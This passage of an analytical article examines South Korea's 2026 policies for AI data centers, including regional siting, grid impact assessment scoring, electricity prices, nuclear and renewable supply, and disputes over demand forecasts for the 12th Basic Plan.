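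Local governments would struggle to impose any of this alone because they compete with each other for data centers, and an operator that dislikes one county's terms can go to the next. National rules would fix that. They might fit in the review and decision-making system for AI data centers that Ha's committee plans, as Financial News reported in September, or in the special law on AI data centers due to take effect in March 2027. Under that law, the science ministry will collect the permit applications that now go to several agencies and process them with those agencies within 150 days, an official told a seminar covered by inews24 on 29 September. That is probably too little time to negotiate separate terms with every town, so standard conditions would work better.

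When he took office, Ha promised growth shared by the capital and the regions, according to Financial News' *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026). On 26 October he told a meeting at the National Assembly that the country's AI transformation depends on its regional industries. He said he had found enthusiasm and potential there, but that centrally planned policies reached them unevenly, the Electronic Times reported. This criticism applies to his own conditions too, since the central government would write them and someone in each region would have to check that the cheap computing and the jobs arrive.

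### Electricity prices and the grid review

The government has several ways to move data centers out of the capital area. In June it announced a special electricity tariff for AI data centers and faster grid reviews for those outside the capital area. The energy ministry's work plan for the second half of 2026 also includes electricity prices that vary by region, according to Newspim.

Regional prices could deal with the industry's old complaint about line fees. A 40-megawatt center running at full power uses about 350 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of 14 won per kilowatt-hour would roughly cover the extra 5 billion won. That discount, 7 percent of a price of 200 won, looks achievable, although someone has to pay for it.

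Shin Dong-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, a state research institute, suggested at the September seminar that regional operators should also get tax cuts and pay less toward power facilities. But he wanted operators, not households, to pay for the grid reinforcement they make necessary. These two ideas are compatible only if the discounts go to places where the grid already has spare capacity. Park Chan-kook, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, pointed out that data center contracts usually last 10 to 20 years, while power plants and grids last 30 to 50. If an operator leaves after 15 years, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost of the plants and grid built for it. Park therefore wants operators to pay for equipment that serves only them.

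The other main tool is the grid impact assessment, a review that a large new electricity user must pass before connecting to the grid. A pilot began in August 2024 for users asking for 10 megawatts or more. On 16 November 2026 the energy ministry brought in new rules, which raise the pass mark for data centers in the capital area from 70 to 75. The mark stays at 70 for everyone else. The Electronic Times set out the scoring a day earlier:

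| What the reviewers look at | Points |
|---|---|
| Spare power supply | 25 |
| How hard it is to secure that supply | 20 |
| Measures to limit the effect on supply | 10 |
| Electricity self-sufficiency | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |
| Effect on spreading out demand | up to 15 added or deducted |

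Some smaller bonuses and deductions also apply. The last line of the table can matter much more than the new pass mark. If a project in the provinces gained the full 15 points and a similar one near Seoul lost 15, they would be 30 points apart before reviewers applied the stricter standard.

The scoring could also reward some of what Ha asks for, because local benefits and measures to protect the grid each earn up to 10 points. But a project in a region with plenty of power may pass easily without them, which would leave the operator no reason to offer more. Many of the small centers Ha wants beside industrial parks would not need the review if the pilot's 10-megawatt threshold still holds.

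The pilot started slowly, with no applications in its first four months, according to 비즈한국. By the end, the reviews covered 28 data center projects in the capital area, totaling 1.9 GW, and 64 elsewhere, totaling 7 GW. Almost 80 percent of the capacity was outside the capital area, a big change from 2023, when 82 percent of planned data centers were inside it, though the older figure counts buildings instead of capacity, so the two aren't strictly comparable. inews24 noted that it is uncertain how many of the 64 will exist in a few years. The ministry seems to have doubts too, because it has banned companies from transferring their review results to others, to discourage applications for projects unlikely to go ahead.

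### Objections from industry and residents

Distance from customers is a problem only for some uses. A few milliseconds of extra delay make no difference to someone using a chatbot, but they can matter for financial trading or for keeping two copies of a database in step. Poor network connections are a stronger objection. Jang Hye-deok, who heads the Korean branch of the data center company Equinix, said at the September seminar that a center with plenty of power and cooling can still fail as a hub if it is poorly connected. Cloud companies want a choice of networks at a site and spare routes in case one fails. Connections matter much less for training, which supports Ha's idea of treating training differently.

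The industry also calls the new pass mark unfair because it singles out data centers, and the complaint has some merit. The government is speeding up grid connections for the Yongin chip plants, whose promised 15 GW is about eight times the capacity of all the capital-area data centers in the pilot. The best defense of the higher mark is that chip plants need their suppliers and engineers nearby, while a training center can move fairly easily. But the mark also applies to inference centers in the capital area, even those whose customers are there, and to companies that had already submitted their assessments but not yet received a result. At the September seminar, Lee Je-hun of the Federation of Korean Industries, who had analyzed 97 Korean data centers, called for separate policies for training and inference, which Ha's own reasoning also supports.

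Moving data centers out of the capital area doesn't end local opposition, either. In an August report for Pressian, 손 warned that the national plan was creating the conditions for conflict. In Daum's report on Ulsan, a researcher at the Korea Data Center Alliance named public opposition and power as major obstacles. In 2019, residents of Yongin forced Naver, where Ha then worked, to move a planned data center, which it built in Sejong.

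## Whether Korea has the electricity

On 27 January 2026, while still the president's AI secretary, Ha wrote on Facebook that the Lee government had "never" pursued a nuclear phase-out and had always wanted a pragmatic mix of energy sources. He added that "Energy is science" and promised a policy that would match the needs of AI data centers and other growing industries. The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo of Presidential Office Says "Lee Administration Never Pursued Nuclear Phase-Out"* reported the post.

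### Nuclear power and the energy mix

Ha was commenting on energy minister Kim Sung-hwan's announcement the day before that the government would build the new reactors in the 11th Basic Plan for electricity, which it had inherited from its conservative predecessor. (The government writes a new basic plan every two years, and each one covers 15 years.) The state nuclear company aims to get construction permits in the early 2030s and finish the reactors in 2037 and 2038. The ministry had been less keen until a national survey showed overwhelming support for nuclear power.

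"Never" is true of the Lee government if a phase-out means a formal decision to give up nuclear power, but not of the Democratic Party, which Ha joined three months later. Moon Jae-in, the party's previous president, announced a phase-out in 2017 and scrapped several planned reactors, and Lee ran for president in 2022 on a promise to build no new ones. The Yonhap reporter 이 (2026) recalled in *'3대 메가' 업고 '脫탈원전'서 더 가는 정부…"원전 추가 검토"* that Lee's government was still cautious about new reactors at first, saying there was nowhere to put them. So the environmental groups that accused the government of abandoning the phase-out were describing a real change, and "always" is the weaker half of Ha's claim.

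A pragmatic mix could contain almost any proportion of nuclear, renewable and gas power, and Ha has not proposed specific shares. He has been more specific about equipment, calling in September for investment in power plants, lines, storage and backup supplies. These make sense as a package because each covers a different kind of shortage. Backup units keep a data center running through the first minutes of a power cut. Large batteries shift electricity by a few hours, for example from midday to evening. Lines move it between regions, and only power plants add to the total. A new solar farm can't sell its output without a line, and a new line is of little use if there is no spare power at the other end.

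최's account of the speech gives no amounts and doesn't identify who should pay. Two days earlier, a journalist had asked Ha to name the most urgent regulation to fix and the weak link in the AI supply chain. He named data center permits and then talked about GPUs, which he said Korea still lacked and should buy from more than one supplier. In inews24's transcript, he mentions power only in a list of things the supply chain connects.

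### The 260,000 Nvidia chips

That answer was typical of Ha, who since his years at Naver has usually treated chips as what Korea is short of. On 31 October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Korea with 260,000 Blackwell GPUs: 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 for Naver's cloud business. Ha called the deal a "win-win" in an interview three days later. According to Asia Business Daily, he said that Nvidia saw Korea as a promising place to prove AI in factories, and that Korean researchers go abroad partly because they have no GPUs at home. Its account includes no comment from him on electricity.

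Others raised the question at once. The Korea Herald's editorial *South Korea's AI test* (2025) called energy "the first constraint" and estimated that the 260,000 GPUs would need roughly 1 GW, or about 3.8 kilowatts each. That looks high. A Blackwell GPU draws a little over 1 kilowatt, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling might add as much again. Naver's Sejong expansion, with 200 megawatts for roughly 100,000 GPUs, comes to 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, all 260,000 would need about 0.5 GW and use 4.6 TWh a year at full power.

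This is nearly as much as all of Korea's data centers used in 2023, but less than 1 percent of the 596 TWh the country generated in 2025. Even the editorial's 1 GW would use only about 1.5 percent of that, so Ha could reasonably leave electricity out of a conversation about the Nvidia deal. The June 2026 plan is 18 to 35 times as large, depending on which estimate for the chips is right.

### How much 18.4 GW would use

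At most, 18.4 GW of data centers could use 161 TWh a year, more than a quarter of what Korea generated in 2025. Actual use would be lower because no data center runs at full power all year. At a government forum on 20 August, Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute estimated it at about 121 TWh, according to ZDNet Korea. He expected 20 GW of chip plants to use another 140 TWh. Together, the data centers and chip plants would add 38.4 GW and about 260 TWh of demand, equal to 44 percent of Korea's generation in 2025.

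Existing data centers suggest a much lower figure. They used 5 TWh in 2023, according to the institute's research as reported in *AI 데이터센터, 전력 더 끌어오기보다 '덜 쓰기'로⋯구글·엔비디아 20여개사 연합* (최, 2026). If their capacity was about 2 GW, the figure 손 gives for 2024, they drew less than 30 percent of it on average.

| How hard the 18.4 GW runs | Average share of capacity | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | 100% | 161 |
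| Park's estimate | 75% | 121 |
| Same rate as Korean data centers in 2023 | about 29% | 46 |

Part of the gap comes from how operators reserve power. They request enough for a full building, but they fill it with servers over several years and keep some capacity spare in case equipment fails. Ordinary servers also sit idle for much of the day, whereas a training run keeps AI chips running around the clock. An owner who has spent tens of trillions of won on chips that quickly lose value will also want to run them at night.

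So 75 percent is a plausible rate for an AI data center that has customers, but far too high for one that is half empty. If companies built all 18.4 GW and customers took only half of it, the centers would use about 60 TWh. Ha's split between training and inference also matters a little, because small centers beside factories would use less power when the factories are closed. They would still need nearly as much power at the busiest hour, which determines how many power plants and lines the country needs.

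The Korea Energy Economics Institute has also forecast that data centers will use 65 TWh in 2060, or 135 TWh if AI spreads faster. Park's estimate of 121 TWh for 2035 is nearly as high as the institute's higher figure for 2060, but Park calculated what the announced data centers would use if companies built and filled them all, while the institute forecast how demand is likely to grow. At 75 percent of capacity, 65 TWh would run about 10 GW of data centers, roughly today's total plus the first phase of the plan. On the institute's lower forecast, Korea would hardly need the second phase even in 2060, unless foreign customers filled it.

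### What could be ready by 2029

Foreign customers are the reason for Ha's 2029 deadline, and delays in connecting to the American grid are a good argument for it. Connecting a large AI data center takes five to seven years or more in the main US regions, according to 최. A company that applied now would wait until at least 2031, so a Korean site with power in 2029 would be valuable to it. But a Korean site that opened in 2030 would still provide power sooner, so the deadline seems less strict than Ha suggests.

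A bigger risk for his plan is that American companies find the power at home. By September 2026, Google, Nvidia and 19 other companies had formed an alliance to promote data centers that use less electricity when the grid is busy. They say this could free up to 100 GW on existing American power lines. A sixth of that would cover the 15 GW American shortfall that SK Telecom forecast for 2030. But regulators and power companies have yet to agree to the faster connections the alliance wants, and Google admits that some data centers can't adjust their electricity use.

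Korea's energy minister told the August forum that companies can prepare a chip plant or an AI data center in two or three years, but that preparing the electricity takes much longer. The new reactors will miss Ha's date by eight or nine years. Assuming two 1.4 GW units that run 85 percent of the time, they would supply about 21 TWh a year, about a sixth of what Park expects the data centers to use. Reactors already under construction will come sooner, but planners were counting on them before the mega-projects were announced.

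Offshore wind is too late as well, since the institute expects commercial operation between 2030 and 2035. Completion dates for transmission lines are hard to predict. The institute expects 30 of the 54 grid projects in the 11th Basic Plan to be late. One line on the west coast, from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, opened in 2025, more than twelve years behind schedule. On 20 August the National Assembly passed laws that let private companies help build the national grid, which may bring in money and builders but won't resolve the objections of villagers along the routes.

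Solar farms and batteries could be ready. The institute calculates that 80 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind, the target for 2030, would generate about 150 TWh a year, and some of that capacity already exists. Each gigawatt of data center running at 75 percent would need the output of about 4.4 GW of this mix, so the 8.4 GW in the first phase would need about 37 GW, more than a third of the target. The same data centers would need about 88 GWh of storage to run through 14 hours of darkness on solar power alone, and more in a cloudy week. This strongly supports Ha's view that the country has to invest in storage as well as generation.

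The other option is to get more out of existing plants. Korea can keep its older reactors running, as the institute recommends, but that mainly avoids losing supply. Gas plants can run for more hours, and they are the most likely source of extra power on a winter night in 2029. If gas supplied the entire first phase, the plants would emit roughly 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The minister told the Electronic Times in September that he would not meet rising demand with more coal and gas. Ha hasn't said how much gas his pragmatic mix would include, which is the most urgent question given his deadline.

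Data centers could reduce the problem themselves. In a test in December 2025, a cluster of 96 Nvidia GPUs cut its power use by 30 percent within 40 seconds of an emergency signal while keeping its most important jobs running. If the whole first phase could do the same, it would free about 1.9 GW when the grid is most strained, more than a large nuclear reactor supplies. A test on 96 chips is weak evidence for a system of about 4 million. But Ha says operators should help stabilize the regional grid, and this kind of rapid reduction is something he could ask of them.

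In August, Ha named slow permitting as the obstacle. If faster permits covered only the buildings, companies would finish construction sooner but then have to wait for electricity.

### Whether the southwest has enough

The government's case depends heavily on the southwest, and two officials defended it on the radio on 3 July. Kim Woo-chang, the presidential secretary for AI policy, addressed doubts about power for the new chip plants in the region. He said the southwest already had plenty of renewable energy and could add more, according to Segye Ilbo.

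The energy minister was more careful, saying that Honam's renewables, the Hanbit nuclear plant and the gas plants due to replace coal in neighboring Chungcheong could together supply the chip plants as currently planned. If the chip complex grew, he said, renewables alone would struggle to provide power 24 hours a day, and the government should quickly consider more reactors. A day earlier, he had said the government could not force a reactor on residents who opposed it, Edaily reported.

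South Jeolla generates more than twice the electricity it uses, as 이 notes, which supports Kim Woo-chang's argument. But the surplus already goes to customers elsewhere, so a data center that uses it in South Jeolla leaves less for them. Using power locally reduces the need for transmission lines but doesn't add to the national supply. A local data center could, however, use some of the solar power that grid operators have to turn away on sunny days when the lines are full.

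In Gwangju in August, Ha similarly presented South Jeolla's power supply as one of the region's strengths. In a speech five days later, he called for storage and power lines, which partly answers the objection that solar power stops at night. He hasn't addressed the other objection, that chip plants and data centers would compete for the same surplus. He also hasn't said whether Korea should build more reactors than the 11th Basic Plan contains, a possibility the minister and the president's chief of staff have both raised.

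### The demand forecast

The official forecast for data centers changed twice in 2026. In April the experts preparing the 12th Basic Plan, which runs to 2040, expected data centers to need 4.0 GW when demand peaks in 2040. In August, after the mega-projects, they raised this to 11.9 GW. They also raised their forecast for the national peak by as much as 26.8 GW, to 165 GW, as 이 (2026) reported in the Electronic Times article *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다*.

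The experts said they had counted only projects with concrete plans, but critics doubted it. At the August forum Sung Won-gi, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked whether the planners were overestimating demand again, this time because of AI and chips. Park replied that Korea needed storage and reliable carbon-free power, which didn't really answer the question. Climate Media Hub, an advocacy group, complained that the ministry had not published its model or data in April and that the estimate of extra demand depended on what companies told the ministry, according to inews24. Choi In-seon, a director at the energy company H Energy, wanted to see what the planners had assumed about the efficiency of future chips. Those assumptions matter a great deal in a forecast for 2040, though more efficient chips may also lead people to use more AI.

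On 26 October the minister conceded much of this to a parliamentary committee. He said that fewer projects were definite than he had expected, and that companies had made "very hopeful" estimates when the government announced the mega-projects. 송 (2026), in *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*, reported that the minister did not want to put vague demand into the plan. Even the committee's chair, who belongs to the governing party, had asked whether the ministry included the AI demand without enough checking, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 기후부, AI 전력수요 검증도 없이 반영했나…실현 가능성 '의문'*.

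The ministry is considering a cut of 3 to 4 GW, according to 서울신문's *“AIDC 전력 수요 생각보다 안 커”… 3~4GW 제외될 듯* (2026). That would leave 8 or 9 GW in 2040, less than half the data center capacity promised for 2035 in the June plan. Data centers rarely draw all the power they could, but even if they ran at 75 percent of capacity, 8 or 9 GW would be enough for only 10 to 12 GW of data centers.

A forecast can also be too low. If the planners leave out 4 GW and the companies build it, the power plants and lines will come late, and Park warned that putting off decisions would leave fewer carbon-free options after 2035. But if they include it and the companies don't build, other customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs. Lines and storage in the southwest are probably the safest to build first, because the chip plants and solar farms there need them anyway.

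Ha has not answered the criticism of the forecast, even though the minister's admission undercuts his own remark in September about the many data centers Korea was securing. To people who think the pace is too fast, he replies in effect that the competition won't wait. According to 안's report, he calls the years until at least 2030 a "golden time". A residents' group from Miryang and Cheongdo, where people have long protested against transmission towers, complains that the government rushed the public debates on the plan. Ha's argument is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't address that complaint.

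Ha does have ways to respond. He told reporters on 31 August that the committee can have AI work included in the government's yearly evaluation of ministries and gives its opinion on AI budgets. He also promised to check whether the mega-projects turn into real investment. The most useful result would be a public list showing how much of the 18.4 GW has a site, a customer and a grid connection.

The 12th Basic Plan was supposed to be ready in October. A citizens' panel on the future of nuclear power will now meet from 11 to 13 December, and the minister expects to take the plan to the National Assembly in late December or early January. The plan is meant to set figures for the mix of nuclear and renewable power and for the cuts in coal and gas, which Ha's January post did not specify.
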